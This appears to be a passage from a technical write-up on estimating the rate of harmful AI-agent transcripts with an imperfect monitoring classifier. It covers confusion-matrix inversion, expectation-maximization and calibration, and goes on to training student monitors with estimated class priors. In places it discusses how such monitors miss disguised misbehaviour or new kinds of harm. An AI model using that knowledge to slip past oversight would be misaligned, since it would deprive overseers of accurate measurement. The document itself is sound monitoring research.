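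If a prior of one half only raises the share of examples flagged, engineers just need to move the threshold. If it also lowers recall among the top scores, but the true prior does not, they would have to change the loss. If it does neither, the model probably doesn't fit the hardened labels closely enough during a short finetuning run for the prior to matter.

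## Estimating the true class balance from an imperfect supervisor

The experiment above gives one student the true base rate as its prior. In practice, developers don't know that rate and have to estimate it, and the supervisor's labels are the obvious place to start.

### Why counting flags overestimates rare harm

With TPR and FPR for the supervisor's true and false positive rates,

flagged share = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)

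In the running example, the supervisor flags 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0575, or 5.75%, of the transcripts, although only 1% are harmful. It would still flag 5% if none were harmful.

Counting flags gives the true base rate of harm only when missed harms and false alarms are equal in number. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens at a base rate of FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 20% for this supervisor. The count is too high when the true base rate is below 20% and too low when it is above.

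The correction can therefore be tiny for common classes. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in add-on skills for AI agents. The classifier was about as accurate as the supervisor in the running example, with a true positive rate of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. It flagged 26.1% of the skills, and the corrected figure was 26.5%. If only 1% of the skills had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged 6.6%.

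For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend computing the class prior from the weak labels. With hard labels, this estimate has the same bias. With soft labels, it can be much further off. Suppose the supervisor's soft labels are calibrated on a balanced dataset, so a flagged transcript gets a probability of 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or 0.94, and an unflagged one gets 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or 0.17. On the 10,000 transcripts, these labels average 21.8%. They would average 1% only if they were calibrated to a base rate of 1%, which is the number the developer is trying to find.

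### Inverting the confusion matrix

If the two error rates are known, solving the equation for π removes the bias:

π = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lipton and colleagues derive the same correction for any number of classes. A developer first runs the classifier on trusted examples, whose true classes are known and which the classifier did not train on. This gives the confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each label. The developer then runs the classifier on the new, unlabelled data and counts how often it gives each label. With two classes, the counts and the matrix give two equations:

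0.0575 = 0.80 π + 0.05 (1 − π)

0.9425 = 0.20 π + 0.95 (1 − π)

Inverting the matrix means solving these equations. Here each one follows from the other, but with more classes the developer needs the whole system.

The derivation assumes label shift, so the error rates measured on the trusted examples also apply to the new data. The classifier can be biased and poorly calibrated, but it must flag the two classes at different rates. The trusted examples must also include every class that occurs in the new data.

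This method doesn't need the trusted examples to have the same class balance as the new data. Lee and colleagues compare it with four methods that do. The table shows the results of applying all five to the running example, where half of the trusted examples are harmful.

| Estimator | Estimate of the 1% base rate |
|---|---|
| Share of new transcripts that the supervisor flags | 5.75% |
| Harmful share of the trusted examples | 50% |
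| Flagged share, minus the supervisor's average error on the trusted examples | 13.25% |
| Average probability of harm given each label, taken from the trusted examples | 21.8% |
| Confusion-matrix inversion | 1% |

The third method is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a popular way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. On the balanced trusted examples, the supervisor flags 42.5% when the true share is 50%, so the method adds 7.5 points to the flagged share. At a base rate of 1%, it should subtract 4.75 points.

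### Expectation-maximization

Matrix inversion uses only the supervisor's yes-or-no answers. An older method uses its full scores. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, trace it to a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. It needs a classifier with calibrated scores and a known class prior ρ. Let s be the score of a transcript. The method works as follows:

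1. Start with a guess for π, such as ρ.
2. Convert every score from the prior ρ to the current guess: s·(π/ρ) / [ s·(π/ρ) + (1 − s)·(1 − π)/(1 − ρ) ].
3. Average the converted scores and use the result as the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Step 2 is the change of prior from the background section, written with probabilities instead of log-odds. With the soft labels of 0.94 and 0.17 and a first guess of 50%, the next guesses are 21.8%, 9.9%, 5.8% and 4.1%. The guess is 1.7% after ten rounds and 1.2% after twenty, and it settles at 1%. Towards the end, each round closes about a tenth of the remaining gap, so a developer who stops after a few rounds gets an estimate that is still biased towards the first guess.

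No round lowers the likelihood of the observed scores. Leaving out a constant, its logarithm is

Σ ln[ s·π/ρ + (1 − s)·(1 − π)/(1 − ρ) ]

This function of π is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and a general-purpose optimiser can find it faster than these rounds do.

With only two distinct scores, maximum likelihood gives the same answer as matrix inversion. With more finely varying scores it is more precise, because it takes into account that a transcript just above the threshold is weaker evidence of harm than one far above it. In the earlier example with normal distributions, harmless scores are centred on −1 and harmful scores on +1, and here 1% of 10,000 transcripts are harmful. If the developer knows both distributions exactly, the standard error of the estimate (its typical sampling error) is 0.54 percentage points using only whether each score exceeds 0, and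 0.25 points using the full scores.

Garg and colleagues tested the methods on these same distributions, including at a base rate of 1%, and on two image datasets. Maximum likelihood had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than matrix inversion, depending on how far the base rates had moved. When they limited maximum likelihood to the information in the confusion matrix, it did about as well as matrix inversion. They conclude that its advantage comes from the finer scores rather than from maximising a likelihood.

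### Why calibration matters

Maximum likelihood treats the classifier's scores as correct probabilities. Garg and colleagues prove that it converges to the true base rates if the classifier is calibrated on the trusted data and its confusion matrix is invertible. Matrix inversion does not also require calibration, because the confusion matrix measures how much evidence each label provides.

They illustrate the danger with the same two normal distributions and a classifier that reports only two scores. On balanced data it is right 84% of the time. If it reports a confidence of a instead of 0.84, the estimate of π is off by

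(a − 0.84) · (1 − 2π) / (2a − 1)

If the classifier reports 0.95, the estimate is about 13% when the true rate is 1%. If it reports 0.80, the best-fitting value is negative, and the method returns 0. The error is zero for any a when π is one half, so a developer who tests the method on balanced data would not notice that the classifier is miscalibrated.

The remedy is to recalibrate the scores on held-out trusted examples. Garg and colleagues rescale the log-odds and add a separate correction for each class. They also split the remaining error into a part caused by the limited number of unlabelled examples and a part caused by miscalibration. Collecting more unlabelled examples reduces only the first part.

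### How precise the estimate is

For matrix inversion, Lee and colleagues use the approximate variance

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + π² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

where q is the flagged share, n the number of unlabelled transcripts, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of trusted harmless and harmful examples. The square root is the standard error.

Sampling error in the flagged share of 10,000 transcripts contributes 0.3 percentage points to the standard error of the estimate. If the developer measured the false positive rate on 1,000 harmless examples, that contributes another 0.9 points, nearly as large as the base rate. Measuring the true positive rate on 100 harmful examples contributes 0.05 points. The combined standard error is 0.96 points, so an estimate of 1% has a 95% confidence interval from below zero to 2.9%.

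Uncertainty in the false positive rate contributes the most error because that rate applies to 99% of the transcripts. Lowering this contribution to 0.1 points would take about 83,000 trusted harmless examples. Running the supervisor on more transcripts reduces only the 0.3-point part of the error.

Lee and colleagues also give an approximate rule for dividing a labelling budget between the classes. For the running example, it gives about eight harmless examples for each harmful one. The rule uses the flagged share in place of the base rate, which makes little difference when the judge is nearly perfect or the class is common. Minimising the variance formula directly instead gives about 54 harmless examples for each harmful one.

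A stricter threshold can help even though it catches fewer harmful transcripts. Under the normal distributions, flagging scores above 0 catches 84% of harmful transcripts, and measuring the false positive rate on 1,000 harmless examples contributes 1.7 points of error. Flagging scores above 1.5 catches only 31%, but that error falls to 0.8 points because false positives are much rarer.

Which transcripts people label also matters. The table compares several ways of estimating the 1% base rate with the running supervisor and 10,000 unlabelled transcripts.

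| Trusted labels | Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful examples | Matrix inversion | 0.96 |
| 1,100 random transcripts | Prediction-powered inference | 0.71 |
| 1,100 random transcripts | Share that are harmful, ignoring the supervisor | 0.30 |
| 1,100 random transcripts | Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | 0.29 |
| 200 random flagged transcripts and 100 harmful examples | Flagged share × precision / TPR | 0.19 |

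Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than matrix inversion in large samples if the trusted labels are a random sample of the same population. In this example, though, both are much worse than ignoring the supervisor. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which chooses how much weight to give the supervisor, sets that weight to only 0.12 and gains almost nothing.

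Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. At a base rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 80%, the condition requires a false positive rate below about 0.5%. They tested seven language models as judges of chatbot replies, a task with far more balanced classes than in this example, and none met the condition there.

The estimate in the last row of the table doesn't use the false positive rate. People read 200 of the flagged transcripts and find that about 14% are harmful. Multiplying 5.75% by 14% gives the share of all transcripts that are both flagged and harmful, 0.8%, and dividing that by the true positive rate of 0.80 gives 1%. This method is far more precise for the same effort, but it depends on the 100 known harmful examples being as easy to catch as the harmful transcripts in the full set.

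### Negative estimates and near-singular matrices

If the developer happens to measure a false positive rate of 6% instead of 5%, the estimate becomes (0.0575 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.06), or −0.3%. With 1,000 trusted harmless examples, the estimate is negative about 15% of the time. A negative estimate means the developer can't distinguish a rate of 1% from zero with this data, not that the method has failed.

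Lipton and colleagues replace negative class weights with 0, because a negative weight in a training loss would reward the model for mistakes. This makes the estimate too high on average, though only slightly in the running example, at about 1.1%. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study base rates that drift over time in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*. They re-estimate the rates by matrix inversion with each new batch of unlabelled data. In the running example, about a fifth of batches of 500 transcripts would give a negative estimate, even with exact error rates. Bai, Zhang and colleagues keep the negative values so that the errors average out over many batches, but an error in the measured false positive rate is the same in every batch, so averaging does not remove it.

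Estimates become much less stable when the supervisor barely distinguishes the classes. If it flags 30% of harmful transcripts and 25% of harmless ones, dividing by TPR − FPR multiplies every error in the flagged share by 20. Measuring the false positive rate as 24% instead of 25% changes the estimate from 1% to 17.5%, and measuring it as 26% changes it to −24%. The matrix of these flagging rates is nearly singular, so it almost has no inverse.

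If the matrix is too close to singular, the algorithm of Lipton and colleagues makes no correction and keeps the class balance of the trusted data. They recommend collecting equal numbers of trusted examples from each class when the developer knows nothing about the new base rates. A developer who uses the algorithm and follows this advice will therefore assume a class prior of one half whenever the matrix is too close to singular.

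The regularized estimator, RLLS, makes the same compromise to an adjustable degree. It fits class weights to the observed label counts, where a weight is a class's new share divided by its share in the trusted data, and adds a penalty for moving the weights away from 1. The penalty makes the estimate steadier but pulls it towards the trusted data's balance. If the fitting error and the penalty are both squared, half of the trusted examples are harmful, and the penalty's coefficient is 0.01, the estimate in the running example rises from 1% to 4.3% even without sampling error.

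A Bayesian estimator replaces the single estimate with a probability distribution. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, notes that plain matrix inversion treats the measured confusion matrix as exact. Kimura instead estimates the matrix and the base rates together, so uncertainty about the error rates carries over to the base rates. For the running example, a simplified version with a uniform prior on π gives a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 3.0%. The interval cannot include negative values, but it still reflects the uncertainty in the data.

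Kimura's full model also links similar classes, such as cars and buses, so that the estimate for a rare class can use data from a related one. The link pulls their base rates towards each other. With only two classes, harmful and harmless, it pulls π towards one half. The model learns the strength of this pull from the data, and the pull has less effect as the data grow, but a handful of harmful examples may not be enough to overcome it.

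### Wrong estimates that look sound

All these confidence intervals assume label shift. If the assumption fails, the estimate can be precise and wrong.

Suppose agents start working on a new topic, which comes to make up a fifth of the harmless transcripts. The supervisor wrongly flags 10% of these transcripts instead of the usual 5%. Its overall false positive rate rises to 6%, and it now flags 6.74% of all transcripts. A developer who still uses the old rate of 5% estimates that 2.3% of transcripts are harmful. With 100,000 trusted examples from the old topics, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.6% to 3.0%, which excludes the true rate of 1%. If there were no harmful transcripts, the estimate would still be 1.3%.

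Harmful behaviour can change too. If half of the harmful transcripts involve a new kind of misbehaviour that the supervisor flags no more often than ordinary work, the flagged share is 5.375% and the estimate is 0.5%, because the method counts the new misbehaviour as harmless. Staged training examples can also make the estimate too low. If the supervisor catches 80% of staged misbehaviour but only 40% of the real kind, the estimate is 0.47%. Collecting more transcripts makes these estimates more precise but does not correct their bias.

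The flagged share alone can't show that label shift has failed, because any share between 5% and 80% corresponds to some possible base rate. Detailed scores allow a partial check, because under label shift every threshold should give roughly the same estimate of π. Suppose a new topic raises the scores of a fifth of the harmless transcripts in the normal example by 0.5. The estimate is then 5.3% with a threshold of 0 and 2.1% with a threshold of 1.5. Neither estimate is close to 1%, but they differ by more than sampling error would explain.

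Lipton and colleagues propose a more general version of this check. The developer reweights the trusted examples to match the estimated base rates and then tests whether they resemble the new data. A mismatch is evidence against label shift, but the test can miss violations, because misbehaviour that closely resembles ordinary work leaves the scores unchanged.

Changes over time are easier to estimate than levels. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, notes that if a classifier's error rates are the same in two samples, the false positives cancel when one flagged share is subtracted from the other:

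difference in flagged shares = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

If the base rate rises from 1% to 2%, the flagged share rises from 5.75% to 6.5%. Dividing this 0.75-point increase by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is also 0.75, gives the correct rise of one point. With 10,000 transcripts in each sample, the standard error of the estimated rise is about 0.45 points, roughly half that of the estimated base rate itself. The estimate still depends on the false positive rate staying constant, so a new topic that raised the false positive rate would look like a rise in harm.

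### Language-model judges in practice

Researchers now use these corrections when one language model judges another's outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for several models can make the better model look worse. In one test, a judge assessed two models' answers to biology questions. The first model's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but correcting both scores with shared error rates put it 33 points lower, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points lower. The judge was much worse at telling the first model's right answers from its wrong ones than it was for the second model.

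Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR separately for each model, and not sharing error rates if the values clearly differ. That check would have caught the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the values did not clearly differ. The two models were almost equally accurate in mathematics, but the correction put the first model 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A developer who measures a monitor's error rates on one agent and applies them to its successor runs the same risk.

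Trusted samples are often small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of review comments made similar points. The researchers checked the model on 164 pairs, and it wrongly called 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs similar. That is a false positive rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 9%. The study includes this uncertainty in its corrected figures. It may be tolerable when similar pairs are common, but it would make an estimate of a 1% base rate useless.

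*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system for measuring much rarer events. Each day, the system estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. False positives distort such low rates the most, so Pinterest tunes its judge mainly to reduce them. It normally reports the uncorrected share, and applies the matrix correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. In the running example, the false positive rate is 87% of the measured share.

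Dobi and colleagues measure the judge's error rates by having humans check a random subsample of the same daily data. A separate validation set could mislead them, because the judge may make more mistakes on widely viewed or borderline content. When the measured share rises suddenly, they have the judge label the sample again and ask experts to check the most influential positives before accepting the rise as real. This would catch a rise in the judge's false positive rate on a new topic, but only the human checks on the random subsample could find harmful content that the judge has stopped recognising.

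A judge can also flag too little for the correction to work. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic check on its conversations flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Its true and false positive rates were both zero, so the correction divides zero by zero. The check had been mistakenly designed to respond only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, and using those notes as flags might have provided a usable signal. This was a small study of a single company's product, so its numbers may not apply elsewhere.

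Scores can solve a milder version of this problem. If the soft labels from the supervisor in the running example are calibrated at a base rate of 1%, none exceeds 0.14, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing. Lipton and colleagues note that average scores can replace the counts. The average score is 0.112 for harmful transcripts, 0.009 for harmless ones and 0.010 overall, and putting the unrounded values into the same formula gives a base rate of 1%.

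### What remains unknown without true labels

If a developer has only the supervisor's flags, the base rate of harmful transcripts could be anything, because the flagged share also depends on the supervisor's unknown false positive rate and miss rate. A flagged share of 5.75% fits a perfect supervisor and a base rate of 5.75%. It also fits a supervisor with a 5.75% false positive rate if no transcripts are harmful, or one that misses about 94% of harmful transcripts if all of them are.

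A developer can also estimate the class balance π by using three supervisors whose errors are independent within each class. Their answers can combine in eight ways, and because the frequencies of these combinations sum to one, seven of them are independent. That is generally enough to solve for π and the supervisors' six error rates, once the developer knows which class is the harmful one. But language models often make the same mistakes, so their errors may not be independent. If all three miss the same disguised misbehaviour, their agreement would make it look harmless.

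Trusted harmless examples are often easier to obtain than harmful ones, for instance by having people check routine sessions. They reveal the false positive rate but not the true positive rate. Since the true positive rate can't exceed 1, they still give a lower limit:

π ≥ (flagged share − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

In the running example, π is at least 0.0075/0.95, or 0.79%. There is no useful upper limit unless the developer assumes that the supervisor catches some minimum share of harm. If it catches at least half, π is at most 0.0075/0.45, or 1.7%.

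These limits also have sampling error. With 1,000 trusted harmless examples, the standard error of the lower limit is about 0.8 points, so the data are consistent with no harm. Lowering the threshold can bring the limit closer to the true rate, but makes it noisier. In the normal example, lowering the threshold from 0 to −1 raises the limit from 0.81% to 0.95%, but with 10,000 transcripts, it also raises the sampling error from 0.4 to 1.0 points.

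The lower limit also assumes that harmless transcripts haven't changed. If a new harmless topic causes more false alarms, the limit rises just as it would with real harm. The developer has measured only how many transcripts the trusted harmless examples don't account for, and someone has to read a sample of those transcripts to find out whether they are harmful.

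## Training with an estimated class prior instead of a fixed one

A developer who has estimated the base rate of harm can train with that estimate instead of the one half used in the original confidence loss. The estimate will be rough. In the running example, 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful trusted examples gave an interval from below zero to 2.9%. A training method is therefore useful only if it still works reasonably well when the estimate is 0.3% or 3% and the true rate is 1%.

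### A threshold from a queue of predictions

The simplest remedy changes only how the auxiliary confidence loss sets its threshold. The student keeps its last N predictions in a queue and sets the threshold t so that

(number of stored predictions above t) / N = ρ

where ρ is now the estimated base rate. A batch of 32 can't express a share of 1%, so OpenAI's released code marks at least one transcript in every batch. In a queue of 1,000, 1% is ten transcripts, and a batch can go without a positive label. A queue would probably also reduce the small-batch randomness that led *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* to lower α.

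The number of harmful transcripts in a thousand varies by chance, so even a student that ranks perfectly would get two or three hardened labels in a thousand wrong. An error in the estimate matters more, as the table shows for the 10,000 transcripts. The "normal scores" come from the earlier examples. The average targets assume a perfect ranking, hard weak labels and α = 0.75.

| Estimated base rate | Labelled harmful | Truly harmful, perfect ranking | Truly harmful, normal scores | Average target, harmful | Average target, harmless |
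|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30 | 30 | 16 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 32 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 3% | 300 | 100 | 52 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 98 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

With a good ranking, an estimate three times too low does more damage than one three times too high. The low estimate gives 70 harmful transcripts a hardened label of 0, which pulls the average target for harmful transcripts below 0.5. The high estimate adds 200 wrong positives, but these are only about 2% of the 9,900 harmless transcripts. If all 200 come from one narrow topic, however, the student learns to flag that topic.

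Computer vision researchers have tested very similar rules. In *Label Matching Semi-Supervised Object Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022) count how many objects of each class appear in the labelled images, scale the count up to the unlabelled set, and use the score at that rank as the class's threshold. If five of 500 labelled transcripts were harmful, for example, the threshold for 10,000 unlabelled transcripts would be the 100th highest score. On the 20 rarest of 80 object types, average precision was 27.3, compared with 24.0 for the best single cutoff. It rose from 0 to 4.6 for toasters but stayed at 0 for hair dryers under every rule, since the right number of labels doesn't help a model that can't recognise the class.

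Stored predictions also go out of date, because the student changes over the roughly 31 batches that a queue of 1,000 covers. In the normal example, if the log-odds have risen by 0.4 since the typical stored prediction was made, a threshold meant to mark 1% of transcripts will mark 1.6%. *Barely-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes a similar trade-off between keeping more predictions and keeping fresh ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring 10,000 unlabelled images afresh every 1,000 training steps. When they never refreshed the thresholds, performance was very poor.

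A threshold can also fail when many predictions have the same confidence. In *Re-distributing Biased Pseudo Labels for Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation*, He, Yang and Qi (2021) found that 81.3% of the pixels their network labelled as road had a confidence of exactly 1, so no threshold could select the right number. They dropped the surplus at random. Comparing log-odds instead of rounded probabilities would break many such ties.

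All these rules need a class share from outside the model. *ThreshGuide* (2026), a method for labelling organs in 3D scans, points out that two popular adaptive thresholds, FreeMatch and SoftMatch, rely mainly on the model's own predictions for unlabelled data, and it uses labelled scans to guide the thresholds instead. But a small labelled sample gives a poor estimate for a rare class. Xie, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Distribution-Aware Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Multi-Label Learning*, prove that with high probability the share in n labelled examples differs from the share in m unlabelled ones by at most

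√(ln n / 2n) + √(ln m / 2m)

With 1,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled transcripts, this is 8 percentage points, eight times the base rate. The typical error is much smaller, about 0.3 points, but still nearly a third of the base rate.

### Using an interval instead of a single number

Xie and colleagues also tried leaving out the least confident pseudo-labels. Dropping doubtful positives improved their classifier, while dropping doubtful negatives made it worse. They suggest that when positives are rare, false positives do more harm than false negatives. This doesn't contradict the table, because a transcript left out of the student's training doesn't get the wrong label of 0 that a low estimate would give it.

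If the base rate is estimated to lie between 0.3% and 3%, the student could treat the top 30 of its 10,000 ranked transcripts as harmful and the bottom 9,700 as harmless, and use only the weak labels for the 270 in between. With a perfect ranking, every label set to 0 or 1 this way is correct. With normally distributed scores, 16 of the 30 transcripts labelled harmful are actually harmful, another 36 harmful transcripts fall in the undecided band, and 48 are wrongly labelled 0. *DiCaP* (2025) similarly uses two thresholds per class, but derives them from scores on labelled data.

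An interval can also replace the single proportion in Mann and McCallum's penalty. For an interval from L to U and an average prediction f̄, the penalty becomes

- KL(L ‖ f̄) if f̄ is below L
- 0 if f̄ lies between L and U
- KL(U ‖ f̄) if f̄ is above U

The penalty uses average probabilities because the share of flagged transcripts changes in jumps, which gives training no useful gradient. The penalty has no effect on the student when the average is inside the interval.

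This penalty does not work with small batches. Suppose the interval runs from 0.3% to 3% and the student classifies every transcript correctly with complete certainty. In a batch of 32, its average prediction is 0 if no transcripts are harmful, which is below the interval, and at least 3.1% if one or more are, which is above it. The student would therefore be penalized on every batch, even though it made no mistakes. If the average were taken over 1,000 predictions, it would be penalized about 0.3% of the time.

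The penalty is also much better at preventing too many flags than too few. If every transcript has the same probability f̄, the penalty's slope with respect to the intercept is f̄ − U above the interval and f̄ − L below it. The slope is 0.47 for a student that gives every transcript a probability of 0.5, but at most 0.003 in magnitude for one that has collapsed to nearly 0, so the penalty needs a large weight to correct the collapse. If the interval includes zero, as it did with the trusted examples above, the slope at collapse is zero, and the developer has to assume a minimum base rate or find another way to prevent collapse. As with Mann and McCallum's original penalty, a student can still satisfy this one by giving every transcript a probability of 1%.

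### Distribution alignment and DARP

Distribution alignment rescales each soft pseudo-label instead of choosing a threshold. Lee and Kim describe the version in ReMixMatch, a relative of FixMatch, which compares the desired class shares with the model's average predictions over the last 128 batches. For two classes, it amounts to

new odds = old odds × [ρ/(1 − ρ)] / [f̄/(1 − f̄)]

Alignment is the change of prior from the background section, with the student's recent average prediction as the old prior. If a student predicts harm 5.75% of the time on average and the estimated prior is 1%, alignment divides all odds by about 6. A prediction of 0.5 drops to 0.14, but a prediction of 0.99 drops only to 0.94. A student that is confidently wrong about hundreds of transcripts therefore keeps almost all of its false alarms.

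ReMixMatch takes its target class shares from the labelled data. Lee and Kim turn distribution alignment off when the class shares of the unlabelled data are unknown, because it would force the labelled set's proportions on the unlabelled data. With transcripts, alignment could impose the 50/50 split of a balanced validation set.

Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, make the totals match exactly. Their method, DARP, looks for new pseudo-labels ŷ that stay as close as possible to the old ones y:

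minimise Σ KL(ŷ ‖ y) / h(y), subject to Σ ŷ = the estimated number of harmful transcripts

Dividing by the entropy h(y) makes it expensive to change a confident label. For two classes the solution has a simple form:

new log-odds = old log-odds + c · h(y)

where c is the one constant that makes the total come out right. Uncertain labels therefore move the most.

Because DARP matches the estimated total exactly, it is sensitive to errors in the estimate. Suppose a student gives a probability of 0.9 to the 575 transcripts its supervisor flagged and 0.01 to the rest, so the probabilities add up to 612 harmful transcripts. With the correct total of 100, DARP lowers the two probabilities to 0.10 and 0.005, fairly close to the true shares of 0.14 and 0.002. With an estimate of 3%, the flagged transcripts get 0.42. With an estimate of 0.3%, they get 0.006 and the others 0.003, so the supervisor's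 warning is almost lost. Below about 0.25%, the flagged transcripts get a lower probability than the unflagged ones, because DARP moves a label further when its entropy is higher (0.325 for the flagged transcripts, 0.056 for the others). Kim and colleagues also suggest setting small entries to zero first, which would prevent this reversal.

They trained MixMatch, another semi-supervised method, on CIFAR-10 pictures in which the most common class was 150 times as large as the rarest. The ratio in its pseudo-labels grew to 1,046. Across their experiments, DARP with a good estimate of the class shares reduced the error on balanced tests by up to 77% for MixMatch and 53% for FixMatch. When they didn't know the class shares in the unlabelled data, they estimated them by inverting a confusion matrix measured on ten labelled examples per class. That can work when classes differ greatly in size and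 the classifier is good. But for the supervisor in the running example, ten harmless examples would give the estimated base rate a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

### Class weights and logit adjustment

Both of these remedies change how the loss treats each class. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, review them before proposing extensions. Class weighting divides each example's loss by the frequency of its class:

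CE(y, f) / p(y)

At a base rate of 1%, a harmful transcript then counts 99 times as much as a harmless one. Logit adjustment instead adds the prior's log-odds to the student's score inside the loss. For two classes, with σ converting log-odds to a probability, it is

CE(y, σ(score + ln(π/(1 − π))))

The constant accounts for the rarity of harm, so the score has to express only the evidence in the transcript. At test time, the usual practice is to drop the constant, which minimises balanced error. A monitoring team that wants real probabilities should instead add the log-odds of the current base rate. If the training constant came from a wrong estimate, the score shifts during training to make up the difference. When the true rate is 1%, an estimate of 0.3% makes every final log-odds 1.2 too high, and an estimate of 3% makes it 1.1 too low. Evidence of 9 to 1 in favour of harm then gives a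 probability of 23% or 3%, respectively, instead of 8%. The error doesn't change how transcripts are ranked, and a better estimate can correct it later without retraining.

Cortes and colleagues recall an earlier finding that class weights lose their effect once a model separates the training data perfectly, because multiplying a loss of zero by 99 changes nothing. A large student finetuned on a small dataset may well reach that point. Logit adjustment has weaker guarantees when a class is very rare. The bounds that Cortes and colleagues derive for their generalised version worsen at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the rarest class's share. The bounds for their improved class weights, which also give each class its own confidence margin, worsen only as 1/√p. When p is 1%, these factors are 100 and 10. In their image experiments, the improved weights did slightly better when imbalance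 was severe, and generalised logit adjustment did slightly better on common benchmarks.

Neither remedy corrects the supervisor's mistakes. If a developer weights flagged transcripts by the true base rate, the 575 flags carry 86% of the total weight, and most of that goes to false alarms. Logit adjustment errs in the other direction, by underestimating harm. A student trained on flags learns to predict the chance of a flag, which is 15% for a transcript with a 14% chance of being harmful. Shifting the prior from the flagged share of 5.75% to the base rate of 1% lowers that prediction to 3%. The developer should first convert each flag probability f into a harm probability p, using p = (f − 0.05)/0.75. After that, the base rate is already correct for these transcripts.

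### Balanced samples and RLSbench

Another approach is to sample the classes equally during training, so that a prior of one half is correct, and change the prior afterwards, as King and Zeng recommended. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), a method that predicts when a music classifier is wrong, shows how to do this in small batches. Errors are rare, so the method keeps them in a circular buffer and reuses them so that every batch has the same ratio of errors to successes. This is possible because the errors are already identified. With 80 known harmful transcripts and equal classes, one pass through the 9,900 harmless ones would repeat each harmful transcript about 124 times, so the student might memorise them.

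*RLSbench*, by Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), is the largest test of balancing followed by correction. It covers 14 datasets of images, text and tables, with tasks including satellite pictures, tumour detection and toxic comments. In each, a model learns from labelled data in one setting and has only unlabelled data from another, such as a different hospital. The examples within each class therefore change somewhat, which violates strict label shift. The researchers also varied the class shares at random, from no change to severe change, which gave 560 pairs of datasets. They tested 13 existing adaptation methods and trained more than 30,000 models.

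Most methods improved on a model trained only on the labelled data as long as the class shares stayed about the same. Under severe changes, their performance often fell below that of the unadapted model. This happened to FixMatch and other self-training methods too, with the exception of Noisy Student, which retrains a new model on an older model's labels. Garg, Erickson and colleagues then added two corrections:

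1. Before each pass, balance the labelled data by class and the unlabelled data by predicted class.
2. After training, estimate the new class shares p̂ and multiply the probability of each class by its share, rescaling so that the results sum to 1.

Resampling and reweighting together often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class shares changed a lot, but changed it by less than half a point when the shares stayed the same. Resampling helped fairly consistently. Reweighting slightly hurt Noisy Student and two methods that adapt a model at test time when the shift was small, probably because the estimated shares added noise when there was little to correct.

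No method did best on every type of data. FixMatch with both corrections did best on images, but on text the best method was to train on the labelled data alone and reweight the result. This is a warning for anyone monitoring transcripts, because the unlabelled text added nothing beyond what reweighting could provide. When training stopped also changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables, as much as many of the corrections did.

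If two classes start out equal, the benchmark's most severe setting puts one of them below 1% in about a third of random draws. But the benchmark summarises classifiers by accuracy, which can be very high even when a classifier never predicts the rare class.

Later work has relaxed some assumptions. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) uses the benchmark's definition, which lets the examples within a class change by a limited amount, and controls that amount by distorting test images. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) allows some of the labelled sources to be corrupt. *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) criticises methods that assume class sizes in the unlabelled data follow a typical pattern, such as being equal or reversing the order in the labelled data. It reports that one such method estimates class shares less accurately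 when the pattern is arbitrary.

New evidence also supports training on balanced data first. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds in simulations that classifiers become more over-confident as one class becomes rarer. Changing the prior afterwards relies on calibrated probabilities, so it may work worse for a student trained on the natural mix.

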